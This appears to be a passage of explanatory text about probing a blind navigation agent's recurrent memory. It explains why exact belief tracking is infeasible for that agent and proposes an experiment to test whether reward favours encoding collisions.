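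The blind agent can't be keeping a complete belief. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a memory with a simple linear update can track beliefs exactly in some predictable worlds, using one number for each possible state. For the blind agent, a state would include the layout of the whole house, so there are far more possible states than 3,072 numbers could cover. The paper's exact method for agents that choose actions also requires that no action leads from two different states to the same one. Walls violate this requirement, because an agent one step from a wall and an agent already touching it end up in the same place if both go forward.

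A belief about walls also need not include a separate record of whether the last step was a collision. The network has to register the failed step in some form to update its belief, but afterwards only the wall matters for choosing a route. To test whether reward favours the collision signal itself, researchers could retrain the blind agent with an irrelevant random input and probe its memory for both collisions and that input at intervals during training. If collisions became easier to read while the random input became harder, usefulness for the task would be a good explanation for the collision signal.
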